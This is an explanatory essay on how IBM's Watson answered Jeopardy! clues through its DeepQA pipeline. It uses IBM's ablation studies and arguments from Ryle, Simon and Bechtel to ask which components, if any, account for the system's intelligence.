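# Where is the intelligence in a modular AI system? The case of IBM's Watson and DeepQA

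## How did Watson answer a Jeopardy! clue?

Watson was a question-answering computer system that IBM Research built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. In early 2011 it beat the show's two most successful human contestants. It ran on an architecture that IBM named DeepQA, which generates many possible answers to a question, scores the evidence for each one and combines the scores into a ranking. More than a hundred techniques went into the system, and none of them could have played the game alone. Watson is therefore a good case for a general question about systems made of many parts. When such a system does something that takes intelligence in a person, does the ability sit in one of the parts, in the data, in the way the parts fit together, or only in the whole? (IBM later put the Watson name on other products, which are a separate matter.)

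### The game and the match

A *Jeopardy!* board holds thirty clues in six categories. After the host reads a clue aloud, the first of three contestants to press a buzzer gets to respond. A right response adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. As a formality, contestants must phrase the response as a question. Each game also has four clues that involve betting, three "Daily Doubles" hidden on the board and a closing "Final Jeopardy" clue on which every player must wager.

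Jeopardy! clues cover nearly every topic. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) searched a sample of 20,000 past clues for the word in each that names the kind of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is castling. They found 2,500 different words, and the 200 most frequent covered less than half of the sample. A system with excellent lists of presidents, countries and films would therefore still have no relevant list for most clues.

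The wording is often indirect as well. In the category "Lincoln Blogs", the president complains that Secretary Chase has just submitted something for the third time, and says that this time he is accepting it. The answer is "his resignation". Some categories consist of word puzzles. One clue combines a film about a day in the life of the Beatles with a zombie film, and the answer is "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead". Puzzles make up only 2 or 3 percent of clues, but they tend to fill a whole category, so a player who can't solve them loses five clues at once. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host has to explain first.

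A wrong answer costs money, so a contestant also needs to know when not to answer. If a clue is worth v dollars and a player has probability p of being right, answering earns pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v dollars on average, which is a gain only if p is above one half. This calculation ignores the opponents and the state of the game, both of which matter. Ferrucci and colleagues show why a good estimate of p is useful by comparing two imaginary systems, each of which would get 40 percent of all clues right. The first knows exactly which clues it would get right. If it answers only the half of the clues it is most confident about, it gets 40 out of every 50 right, or 80 percent. The second system's confidence scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its accuracy stays at 40 percent however few clues it attempts.

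According to Epstein, Schor and colleagues in *Making Watson fast*, Watson had to produce both an answer and its confidence in that answer by the time the host finished reading the clue, which took about three seconds on average.

IBM analysed nearly 2,000 past games to measure how well winners played. The winners typically got to answer between 40 and 50 percent of the clues, and they were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, got to answer 62 percent of the clues on average and was right on 92 percent of those. IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which ranked among the top five or so in the field's standard evaluation. After IBM spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, PIQUANT answered 13 percent of a sample of 500 clues correctly.

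The match took place at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown, New York. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, was in the audience when Watson won on January 14, 2011, and the match was broadcast a month later. Watson's opponents were Jennings and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. *Weighing Watson's Impact*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Watson had no internet connection during play. All the information it used was stored on 90 servers, which had a total of 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory.

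That result is weaker evidence about question answering than it looks. Two games are a small sample, and the totals also reflect buzzer speed and betting, for which Watson had separate software. In *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, Murdock and Tesauro describe simulations that worked out its wagers and a statistical method for finding the Daily Doubles faster than people can. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a handful of games would reveal little about raw answering ability. They measured the system on thousands of old clues instead, and any argument about Watson's parts has to rest on those measurements.

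### One clue, from the text to the buzzer

IBM's own worked example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned.

The first stage is question analysis. Watson parses the clue (works out its grammar) and marks the focus, meaning the words that the answer could replace to turn the clue into a plain statement. Here the focus is "He". Watson also records the type of answer, if the clue gives it, and any relations it recognises between the answer and the names in the clue. For a clue about a "depression-era grifter flick" starring Robert Redford and Paul Newman, it marks "flick" as the focus and records that Redford and Newman each acted in it. This stage also flags puzzles and clues that contain a smaller question, such as one asking which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States lies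 farthest north. For a clue like this, DeepQA can run the entire system on the inner question and then on the outer one.

Watson then ran a primary search, which looked for text that might contain the answer in its corpus, the texts and databases stored in the system. *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, shows the query for the Redford and Newman clue. The query consists of the clue's content words, with double weight on the two actors' names and one and a half times the normal weight on "flick". Watson sent such queries to more than one search engine and collected up to 50 long documents, 5 short ones and about 20 passages of a sentence or two. It also queried databases directly wherever it had recognised a suitable relation, but in IBM's test this step found the right answer for only 3.53 percent of clues.

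Candidate generation then turns the search results into possible answers, called candidates, for later stages to evaluate. Some of its rules are very simple. If a whole encyclopedia article matches the clue well, its title becomes a candidate. This rule works for a clue about a country singer whom Ronald Reagan pardoned in 1972, because the Wikipedia article on Merle Haggard mentions the singing, the robbery conviction and the pardon. From a short passage, Watson can take every noun phrase that is also the title of a Wikipedia article, since about 95 percent of *Jeopardy!* answers are such titles. That rule would make both men in the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974" candidates.

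The pool at this point contains several hundred candidates, nearly all of them wrong. It is deliberately large because no later stage can recover an answer that the search missed. Ferrucci and colleagues tuned primary search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions. For the finished system, Chu-Carroll and colleagues measured 87.17 percent on 3,344 unseen clues, excluding puzzles and other special types. Most of the failures came from searches that focused on the wrong words. One clue asked which animal a cured meat comes from but also mentioned the chef Mario Batali, and the results were all about Batali.

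Watson then runs a quick preliminary test on the candidate answers, which IBM calls soft filtering. A few scoring programs estimate, for example, how likely each candidate is to be the right type of thing, and roughly 100 candidates pass. Those that fail skip the computationally intensive analysis and go straight to the last stage, where they still have a slim chance of being chosen.

Watson then runs another search for each remaining candidate, with the candidate added to the query, in a step called evidence retrieval. Watson earlier searched for anything related to the clue, but now it searches for passages that mention the clue's words together with a candidate, such as Nixon. One passage it retrieves is the sentence about Ford, Nixon and September 8.

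Watson then uses evidence scorers, components that each rate how well one kind of evidence supports a candidate answer. The final system had 50 of them, according to *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013). One of the simplest adds up the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more weight to words that are rarer in the corpus. This sum doesn't depend on the candidate, so Nixon and Ford get the same score from the passage, which contains "pardoned" and the date. Another scorer uses a sequence-comparison algorithm from molecular biology to measure the longest similar stretches of text. It finds "on Sept. 8, 1974", which supports both men equally well.

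Grammar separates the two, since Ford did the pardoning and Nixon received it. *Structure Mapping for Jeopardy! Clues* (Murdock, 2011) describes the logical-form scorer, which is designed to use that difference. The scorer represents the clue and the passage as two graphs, with terms as nodes and the grammatical or semantic relations between them as edges. It pairs the clue's focus with the candidate, then searches outward from there for more matching terms, checking edges as well as nodes. Each matched term adds to the score, again with more weight for rare terms.

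When "He" is paired with Nixon, the edges agree, because "He" receives the pardon in the clue and Nixon is the object of "pardoned" in the passage. The match can then spread to the two occurrences of "pardoned" and from there to the two dates. Ford is connected to the same verb, but as its subject, so the edge does not fit when "He" is paired with Ford, and Ford gets the lower score.

The simple word-counting scorers were useful alongside the more sophisticated logical-form scorer. Murdock points out that the cruder scorers can draw evidence from passages whose structure has little in common with the clue's, where a comparison of graphs finds almost nothing. Other scorers helped with mistakes that had nothing to do with grammar. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a scorer that compares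 dates ruled out Thoreau. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, the search-engine scores favoured Bolivia because a border dispute had kept it in the news, but the geographical evidence, the passages and the reliability of the sources put Argentina ahead.

All these scores go to the final merger, the last stage, which is trained to rank the candidates and give each one a confidence between 0 and 1. It first joins variants of the same answer, such as "Richard Nixon" and "Richard M. Nixon", and pools their evidence. By this stage each candidate has 550 numbers, or features, according to Gondek, Lally and colleagues in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*. The merger combines these features using weights it learned from about 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. Those clues produced 5.7 million question-candidate pairs, or about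 230 candidates per clue.

Finally, Watson buzzed if its confidence in the top candidate exceeded a threshold. The game-strategy software set the threshold and could change it during a game, so the same confidence could lead to an answer at one point and silence at another. Near the end of a game, Watson could run simulations on the spot to work out whether an attempt was worth the risk.

Early versions of Watson needed two hours to answer a single clue on one processor. Brown and colleagues report a later average of 20 to 30 minutes, with a few clues still taking nearly two hours. Thousands of processors can share most of the work because a scorer can examine one passage for one candidate independently of the others. The Computing Community Consortium (2011), reporting on a talk by Ferrucci, gave an average of three seconds on more than 2,800 cores.

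### How many parts?

Published accounts of Watson give different numbers for its parts, mostly because they count different things. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's deliberately simplified *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* gives its own figure.

| What is counted | Number | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques of every kind, before the match | more than 100 | Ferrucci and colleagues |
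| Algorithms that analyse evidence | "hundreds" | Murdock and Tesauro |
| Scorers, in a simplified description | up to 100 | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Evidence scorers in the full system | 50 | Brown and colleagues |
| Features per candidate answer | 550 | Gondek and colleagues |
| Software projects | more than 130 | Brown and colleagues |

These figures can all be right. Features outnumber scorers partly because many features come from elsewhere in the pipeline, such as the rank at which a search engine returned a passage and the type of question. A software project is a folder of code that the team versioned as a unit. Together, the projects held more than 500,000 lines of Java. For most purposes, the useful unit is the component, a part that engineers can build, replace or remove separately.

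How much a single part of Watson seems to contribute depends on what counts as a part. Of the 50 evidence scorers, 16 judge whether a candidate answer is the type of thing the clue asks for. These are 16 small parts if each scorer is counted separately, but one rather important part if they are grouped by function.

### What could get the credit

Four things in Watson are plausible places to look for its ability.

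One is the algorithms, the general procedures that would work on other problems too. Examples include the sequence-matching method from molecular biology and the logical-form scorer's graph comparison, which researchers first developed for reasoning by analogy.

Watson also used heuristics that people wrote by hand after noticing something about language or the game. It had fixed lists of all possible answers for a few types, such as U.S. presidents. It recognised relations like "acted in" through hand-written patterns, and it had a rule that a first name with a surname is more specific than the surname alone.

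Watson used two kinds of data. It drew answers and evidence from a corpus of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. The training questions were used to set the weights in the final merger, not as a source of answers during play.

The last is the assembled system: the order of the stages, the common format in which components pass on their scores, and the weighting that lets one scorer make up for another's mistakes. The builders favoured this explanation. IBM (2010) listed "Intelligence from the combination of many" among the project's key assumptions, and Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that how they combined the techniques was "far more important than any particular technique". They knew the system better than anyone, but they had also designed the combination, so their claim needs a test.

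The four are hard to separate even within one component. The logical-form scorer runs a general algorithm, but many of the edges in its graphs come from hand-written patterns, and it weights each word by how rare it is in the corpus. The final merger determines how much the scorer's result for Nixon counts, based on the training questions and the other scorers present.

IBM measured a component's contribution mainly by ablation, which means removing the component, running the system again and seeing how much worse it does. The team usually judged performance by end-to-end accuracy, the share of questions for which the complete system ranks the right answer first. Accuracy counts every question, including those on which Watson's confidence would have been too low to buzz, so it doesn't measure how well Watson decided when to buzz. The team ran these tests on clues that no developer had looked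 at and that had not been used in training. Gondek and colleagues add that the final merger has to relearn its weights after every change, because otherwise it would still rely on the scores that had been removed. On 3,508 unseen clues, the full system's accuracy was 71.1 percent, and with all 50 evidence scorers removed it was 50.0 percent.

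## What could it mean for intelligence to be in one part of a system?

"The ability is in this part" can mean several different things, so the fraction of right answers a system loses without a part can't simply be read as that part's share of the ability. Watson lost about 30 percent of its right answers when all 50 evidence scorers were removed. It would lose all of them without the search stage, because the later stages would have no candidates to compare. If these losses were shares of Watson's ability, the scorers and the search would together account for about 130 percent of it.

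### Six meanings, tried on Watson's search

| "The intelligence is in X" could mean | What would show it |
|---|---|
| X is necessary | The system can't do the task without X |
| X is sufficient | X can do the task without the other parts |
| X makes the largest difference | Losing X costs more than losing any other part |
| X has no simple substitute | A crude replacement for X does much worse |
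| X stores the knowledge | Changing the contents of X changes which questions the system can answer |
| X is itself intelligent | X does something on its own that people would call intelligent |

Watson's search stage is a useful test case. It includes the primary search and the rules that pick candidate answers from the results.

The search stage is clearly necessary, but so are the power supply and question analysis, which the search queries depend on. Whether a part is necessary, like how much it contributes, also depends on how finely one divides the system. Chu-Carroll and colleagues found that Watson's accuracy was only about 9 percentage points lower with either document search or passage search alone than with both, so neither type of search is necessary even though the search stage is.

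The search stage is not sufficient either. It produced about 230 candidates per clue, and picking one at random would give the right answer for fewer than one clue in 200. Random picking somewhat understates what search contributes, because the search engines also rank what they find. When Brown and colleagues removed the evidence scorers in an experiment, Watson could still use those rankings, and it got 50 percent of the clues right. Even then, Watson also used question analysis before the search and the trained final merger after it.

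Let r be the share of questions for which the right answer reaches the candidate pool, and let s be the share of those questions for which the later stages rank it first. End-to-end accuracy is then r × s, so it is zero if either number is zero. In the test by Chu-Carroll and colleagues, r was 87.17 percent and accuracy was 71.32 percent, so s was about 82 percent. Accuracy would have risen to 87 percent with perfect later stages, or to about 82 percent with a perfect search. The second figure assumes that the later stages would do equally well on the newly found answers, which is probably optimistic because those questions are harder.

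Whether search makes the largest difference depends on the comparison. Removing search lowers accuracy by all 71 points, while removing the evidence scorers lowers it by 21. But nobody would build a question-answering system without search, so Chu-Carroll and colleagues also tried an ordinary search, close to what many existing systems used. It sent one query to one search engine and took the ten best passages. With all the scorers in place, accuracy was 54.9 percent, about 16 points below the full system. By that measure search matters less than the scorers, but this comparison is also uneven, because it replaces search with an ordinary version and removes the scorers entirely.

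In the same experiment, Watson kept about three quarters of its right answers with just the ordinary search, and the more specialised methods supplied the rest. One clue was about which pair of sense organs a sea horse can move independently. Watson's text searches missed the answer because the fact is obscure. Another method listed the things that a large collection of text most often describes as sense organs, and "eyes" was third.

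There is less reason to say that the search stage stores the knowledge, because the facts are in the corpus and the search programs retrieve them. *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* describes experiments in which IBM's researchers kept Watson's programs the same and changed only the sources, to measure how the texts affected the pool of candidate answers and the final accuracy. The search programs do contain some knowledge of a different kind, such as the extra weight a query gives to an actor's name.

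The search stage is hard to call intelligent. Watson used two open-source search engines, Indri and Lucene, which rank text by statistical measures of how well it matches the query. They would do much the same job for a company's website. IBM's additions made them better at finding answers to *Jeopardy!* clues, but the stage still cannot identify which of its 230 candidates is right.

### Ryle's missing university

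Even if the search stage had been intelligent in its own right, one could still ask which of its parts the intelligence was in.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that some questions of this sort rest on a confusion. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor makes what Ryle called a category mistake by expecting the university to be another building, when it consists of these places and the way they work together. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle* also describes his example of team spirit. Someone watching cricket for the first time learns what the bowlers, batters and fielders do, and then asks whose job it is to provide the team spirit. Nobody has that job, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs.

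The Philosophers' Magazine explains that Ryle was arguing against dualism, the view that the mind is a non-physical thing somehow inside the body. A person who looks for intelligence among Watson's components, which are ordinary programs, is not a dualist but can still make the mistake Ryle described. They could follow a clue through question analysis, search, scoring and merging, and then ask which of these does the thinking, as though thinking had to be another task on the list. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett describes Ryle's targets as errors that everybody can scoff at once someone points them out, but that few people manage to avoid.

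We can ask other questions about the components without making this mistake. Asking how much worse Watson does without its search stage doesn't require an extra ingredient called intelligence. Ryle's visitor could likewise ask where the university does its chemistry or which office issues its degrees, and a guide could point to a building. The university example therefore can't show that every property of a whole lacks a location.

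The accuracy of a quartz clock is a property that can be located mainly in one part. The clock's crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second, a circuit counts the vibrations, and a motor moves the hands forward each time the count is complete. No single part tells the time, but whether the clock runs fast or slow depends almost entirely on the crystal. If the crystal vibrates one part in 10,000 too fast, the clock gains about 8.6 seconds a day, and replacing the hands or the case will not correct it. The error can be traced to the crystal because the crystal vibrates at nearly the same rate whatever the rest of the clock is like, and the other parts pass its error on unchanged.

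Watson's search stage differs from the crystal on the second point. A wider search finds more right answers, but it also adds wrong candidates. Chu-Carroll and colleagues warn that too many wrong candidates can stop the later stages from identifying the right answer. How much a wider search helps therefore depends on how good the scorers are.

### When parts can be studied separately

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a more general account of when this kind of isolation holds. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them.

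His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

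Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. If these rates are written in a square table, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. In a system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building.

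Simon noted that very few conceivable systems have this property, although many natural ones do. He offered a reason in a story about two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts and combines them. The other doesn't, so an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the work is interrupted. Simon estimated that, with a 1 percent chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

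IBM's team had a similar reason to keep Watson's parts separate. Ferrucci told Communications of the ACM that the algorithms interacted only loosely, so their developers did not have to agree with one another. They could work independently as long as the team regularly tested the whole system.

Watson is therefore highly decomposable in how it runs, but much less so in what its parts contribute. The scorer that compares dates gives Thoreau the same score whether or not the geography scorer exists. But that score adds nothing on a clue where other evidence would have ruled out Thoreau anyway, and the final merger sets each scorer's weight by taking all the others into account. Simon had to loosen the idea of near-decomposability for a similar case in economics, where most prices depend strongly on only a few others but consumption is closely linked to nearly every industry. Watson's final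 merger is similarly linked to all the scorers.

### Assigning jobs to parts

This problem is harder for scientists who study the brain, because they don't start with a list of its components. *Discovering complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes a strategy that biologists often use. They divide what a system does into smaller tasks (decomposition) and look for the parts that carry out those tasks (localization).

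The study of language shows how such research tends to develop. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) recounts that Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex in 1861. Bechtel and Richardson call this direct localization, because it assigns a whole ability to a single part. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas, which is complex localization. Later researchers often find that the parts also send signals back to one another, and then need a model of an integrated system.

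Direct localization explains rather little even when it is correct. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, points out that it identifies what produces an effect without explaining how. If all of Watson's skill had turned out to be in one program, IBM would still have needed to explain how that program answered clues. We learn more from knowing that the search stage gets the right answer into the pool and that some of the scorers check its type. These jobs help explain how Watson answered *Jeopardy!* clues because neither job is itself answering clues.

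According to Ylikoski, a function need not belong to one continuous region, and a region can have more than one function. But each part's function must make sense when one studies the part separately. Watson's search stage meets this requirement, since one can measure, without running any evidence scorers, how often the right answer reaches the pool of candidates. When an attempt to localize a function fails, researchers may need to divide the task differently or more finely. They can therefore learn more about how the system is organised from a failure than from a success.

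In some systems, every part has a clear job, but no single part has the ability of the whole, which depends on how the parts are arranged. Bechtel discusses the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel, and as it speeds up, two hinged arms swing outward and rise. A linkage from the arms then closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder had used the governor as an example of a device that doesn't divide into parts with separate operations. Bechtel replies that it does, since the arms respond to speed and the valve controls steam, although neither regulates the engine by itself. If a mechanic reversed the linkage so that the valve opened as the arms rose, the same parts would make the engine run faster and faster.

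Experiments that damage a system can't always distinguish these cases. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. This pattern suggests that A and B use separate pathways, but it doesn't prove it, because Bechtel notes that researchers have produced the same pattern by damaging a single artificial neural network. Similarly, if IBM had disabled the program that finds a clue's focus, the searches might have failed, but this would not show that the program had been finding the answers.

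Some philosophers doubt that the strategy works for brains. *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (Silberstein and Chemero, 2013) argues that neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. Bechtel's paper partly answers an earlier objection of this kind. The macaque's visual system has 32 known areas with roughly 300 connections between them, about a third of all those possible, yet researchers still find that different areas process colour, shape and movement. Dense connections therefore don't rule out a division of labour. Watson certainly has a division of labour, because engineers designed it that way. But "intelligence" could name either one of the jobs its parts do or, like the governor's regulation of speed, something that only the whole arrangement does.

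### Which kind of intelligence?

The answer also depends on what intelligence means. Ferrucci and colleagues described *Jeopardy!* as a task "thought to require high levels of human intelligence". If intelligence means doing such a task well, then component experiments provide direct evidence about it. They can also measure more than overall accuracy. Brown and colleagues describe a measure that counts only the 70 percent of questions on which Watson was most confident, which partly reflects how well it chose when to buzz.

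Intelligence can also mean breadth, the range of problems a system can handle. Researchers can measure a component's breadth by testing it on different kinds of questions. Chu-Carroll and Fan (2011), in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, first tried an older question-answering system on 2,000 *Jeopardy!* clues. The right answer was among its candidates for only 39.3 percent of the clues, compared with 72.1 percent for questions from TREC, the field's standard evaluation. Systems of that generation usually chose an answer type from a fixed list and collected only candidates of that type. Chu-Carroll and Fan suspected that the system did worse on *Jeopardy!* because the clues had too many answer types for this method and used more complex language.

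The redesigned search stage collected candidates first and left later scorers to check their type. With identical settings, it included the right answer among its candidates for 75.3 percent of the *Jeopardy!* clues and 73.0 percent of a set of TREC questions. Because it did about equally well on two rather different sets of questions, the search stage deserves more credit for Watson's breadth than its score on one test would suggest. That breadth was still limited, since both sets consisted mainly of factual questions.

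The experiments are much less relevant to the ability to learn new tasks, which is central to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, because an ablation keeps the task fixed. The final merger relearns its weights each time, but for the same task and from thousands of examples. A relevant experiment would give Watson a new kind of task and measure how much training it needed with and without a given component. IBM's four weeks of work on PIQUANT came closer, but the result reflected the engineers' ability to adapt as well as the program's. After the match, Ferrucci told Communications of the ACM that the system still needed the ability to learn from its own failures.

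Understanding is the hardest of these to test by ablation. Ablations can show whether Watson used grammar or just counted shared words. If Watson did worse on clues like the one about Nixon's pardon without the logical-form scorer, then grammatical relations had affected its answers. Ferrucci seems to have meant understanding in a similar practical sense when he said that his team had "only scratched the surface" of language understanding, since he described the remaining challenge as connecting language accurately to a representation that a system can reason with. But the philosopher John Searle argued that a program can't understand language merely by manipulating symbols, however good its answers are. Someone who agrees with Searle could accept every ablation result and still deny that Watson understood the clues.

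## Did any single algorithm or heuristic carry the performance?

None of Watson's 50 evidence scorers carried the performance. When Brown and colleagues removed one scorer at a time from the full system, accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point, and the drop was usually too small to tell from chance. They compare Watson to a suspension bridge, which stays up if any one cable is removed. A hand-written component that did little more than check spelling seems to have mattered more than any single scorer.

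### Why removing one scorer changed so little

Removing all the scorers lowered Watson's accuracy by 21.1 points on 3,508 unseen clues. Divided evenly among the scorers, that is 0.42 points each, or about 15 clues. IBM found that, with a test set of a few thousand clues, it could usually distinguish two versions of Watson only if their accuracy differed by at least 0.5 points, or about 18 clues here. An even share would therefore usually have been too small to detect.

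IBM used McNemar's test to compare versions of the system. The test counts only the clues that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose adding a scorer corrects b wrong answers and makes c right answers wrong. If the scorer made no real difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, and (b − c)² / (b + c) would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. A scorer that corrected 30 answers and made 15 wrong would exceed that threshold, since 15² / 45 is 5. A scorer that corrected 60 and made 45 wrong would have the same net gain of 15 clues but fall below the threshold, since 15² / 105 is only about 2.1.

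Losses this small could mean that each scorer dealt with its own 15 clues, or that the scorers overlapped so much that the others could nearly always make up for a missing one. Removing one scorer at a time can't distinguish these cases, so IBM also removed whole groups.

One group of 16 scorers checked whether a candidate answer was the right type of thing. Ferrucci and colleagues explain that each scorer kept its own system of types. Watson lost nearly 5 points without this group, and Brown and colleagues found that the most effective scorer alone recovered 3 of them.

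| Answer-typing scorers present | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66 percent |
| Only the best one | 69 percent |
| All except the best one | above 70 percent |
| All 16 | 71 percent |

The third row follows from the finding that removing any single scorer lowered performance by less than a point. If the scorers' gains added up, Watson would have dropped 3 points, to 68 percent, without the best one. The other 15 must have made up for most of what it did. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on which others are present. The same scorer added 3 points by itself but less than 1 point alongside the others, and neither number is a better measure of its real contribution.

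IBM treated the programs that retrieve and score passages as another group, and *Textual evidence gathering and analysis* reports that they too had a substantial effect.

Brown and colleagues also tested components in a much simpler version of Watson. It kept question analysis, search and candidate generation but had only one evidence scorer, which used a program that labels names in a text as people, places and so on. Many components whose effects were hard to detect in the full system raised the simple version's accuracy by 2 to 5 points each. These gains must overlap as well, because eleven components worth 2 points each would add up to 22 points, more than all 50 scorers contributed together.

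Overlap also explains why Watson had so many components that it hardly seemed to need. With a few exceptions, the team counted a new component as a success only after it had improved the whole system's performance. Ferrucci and colleagues found that a technique's effect changed as the team added others that overlapped with it. A scorer could have improved performance by several points when the team added it and by almost nothing by the time of the match, even if nobody had changed its code.

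Other scorers had small effects because they did not apply to most clues. One used a database of places and the relations between them to answer geography questions. It raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on a random sample of the clues it applied to. If one clue in ten were of that kind, the gain over all clues would be 0.19 points, or about 7 clues in 3,508.

The suspension bridge is a good comparison for Watson's scorers but less so for the rest of the system. The parser and the final merger were more like the bridge's towers, because a bridge can't survive the loss of a tower. Question analysis and later stages depended on the parser. *Deep parsing in Watson* (McCord, Murdock and Boguraev, 2012) describes its part in judging how well a passage aligns with the clue. IBM couldn't run Watson without a final merger, so it substituted a very simple version, which lowered accuracy by 4.4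 points.

### Could one method have played alone?

IBM also checked how far a single method could get without the rest of Watson. Ferrucci and colleagues describe two small systems that each used one approach, adapted to *Jeopardy!*. One searched a collection of texts for the words of the clue, offered the titles of the documents it found as answers, and used the search engine's score as its confidence. The other looked up the clue's names in a database and offered related names.

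A *Jeopardy!* player needs to answer a wide range of clues and judge which answers are likely to be right. The text-search system got more clues right than the database system when it had to answer all of them, but its scores were a poor guide to which answers were right. The database system's confidence was more reliable as long as it could recognise the names and match them to its database. It could do this for few clues, so its accuracy fell quickly as it attempted more.

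Complete systems built for other purposes did badly too. PIQUANT, IBM's older system, was right only 47 percent of the time even on the 5 percent of clues it was most confident about. OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, answered 45 percent of one set of TREC questions correctly with the help of live web search. On *Jeopardy!* clues, it answered less than 15 percent correctly.

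These comparisons are somewhat unfair, since IBM limited the work it put into adapting the older systems. But the team also spent many months implementing algorithms from the research literature, ranging from deep logical analysis to methods borrowed from machine translation, and adding them to a standard question-answering pipeline. These additions had no significant effect on *Jeopardy!* performance either. If adding one published algorithm could have produced strong performance, the team would have had a good chance of finding it this way.

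### The rules that people wrote by hand

Hand-written rules are a different kind of candidate, because a rule can encode exactly what a person has noticed about the game. IBM's team tried not to write too many of them. They called building a solution for one narrow problem "mole whacking", and before working on a problem they estimated how much accuracy would rise from solving it completely.

Watson couldn't handle a clue asking for the woman whose love causes the knight in *Ivanhoe* to lose his inheritance. The clue contains both "his" and "her", and Watson couldn't identify which pronoun referred to the answer. The team dropped the problem after finding that such clues were extremely rare, although the difficulty seems common in English.

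Some other unusual kinds of *Jeopardy!* clue came up often enough to justify their own rules. *Special Questions and techniques*, by Prager, Brown and Chu-Carroll, estimates how common each kind was. It appeared in the IBM Journal of Research and Development's 2012 special issue on Watson. A clue can belong to more than one kind.

| Kind of clue | Share of clues | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
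| Spelling or sound constraint | 13% | Category: starts and ends with "A" | Algeria |
| Fill in the blank | 4% | Howard Sackler's play "The Great White …" | Hope |
| Puzzle | 2% | Ian's Scandinavian rodents (a rhyme) | Fleming's lemmings |
| Pun on the answer | 1% | A "stingy" comedian's TV show | Jack Benny |
| Common bond | 0.7% | Fan, form, poison pen | Letters |
| Multiple choice | 0.5% | The southernmost of India, Italy and Iceland | India |

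#### Puzzles

The answer to a "Before & After" puzzle is a made-up phrase that is very unlikely to appear in any text, so ordinary search can't find it. For example, the answer to a clue about the *Jerry Maguire* star who automatically maintains your vehicle's speed is "Tom Cruise control". Watson used hand-written rules to split such a clue into two halves according to its grammar, and generated candidates for each half. It then looked for pairs in which the end of one candidate matched the beginning of the other.

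Watson scored a pair by multiplying the reciprocals of the two ranks by the number of words in the overlap. If "Tom Cruise" ranked second for its half and "cruise control" ranked third for the other, "Tom Cruise control" would score 1/2 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/6. For "Rhyme Time" puzzles, Watson used a pronouncing dictionary to test whether two candidates rhymed. For anagrams, it checked whether the letters in the clue could be rearranged into a Wikipedia title or a name on one of its lists.

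On a set of 10,000 unseen clues, Watson solved 16 of the 20 it recognised as anagrams, 29 of 75 Before & After puzzles and 15 of 49 Rhyme Times. Solving an anagram takes only one successful step, while the other two types need a correct split of the clue and then two successful searches. The 60 solved puzzles are 0.6 percent of the clues, so the routines for these three puzzle types added at most 0.6 percentage points to Watson's accuracy.

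Average accuracy over thousands of clues understates how much the puzzle routines mattered to winning a single game, because puzzle clues come five at a time, as a whole category. A game has two boards with six categories each. If puzzles fill 2 to 3 percent of categories, and categories are independent, the probability of at least one puzzle category among the twelve is between 1 − 0.98¹² and 1 − 0.97¹², or roughly 22 to 31 percent. Ferrucci and colleagues thought that missing every clue in such a category would often mean losing the game.

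#### Question classes

IBM's researchers also chose the classes Watson used to sort clues. A clue's class could determine how Watson generated candidates and which set of trained weights the final merger applied, since a score useful for an ordinary factual clue may be useless for a puzzle. When Watson recognised a multiple-choice clue, it made the listed choices its candidates. If the clue asked which of three countries was farthest south, Watson looked up their latitudes and gave the southernmost a special score. For a fill-in-the-blank clue, it searched passages for the quoted phrase and took the words that filled the blank.

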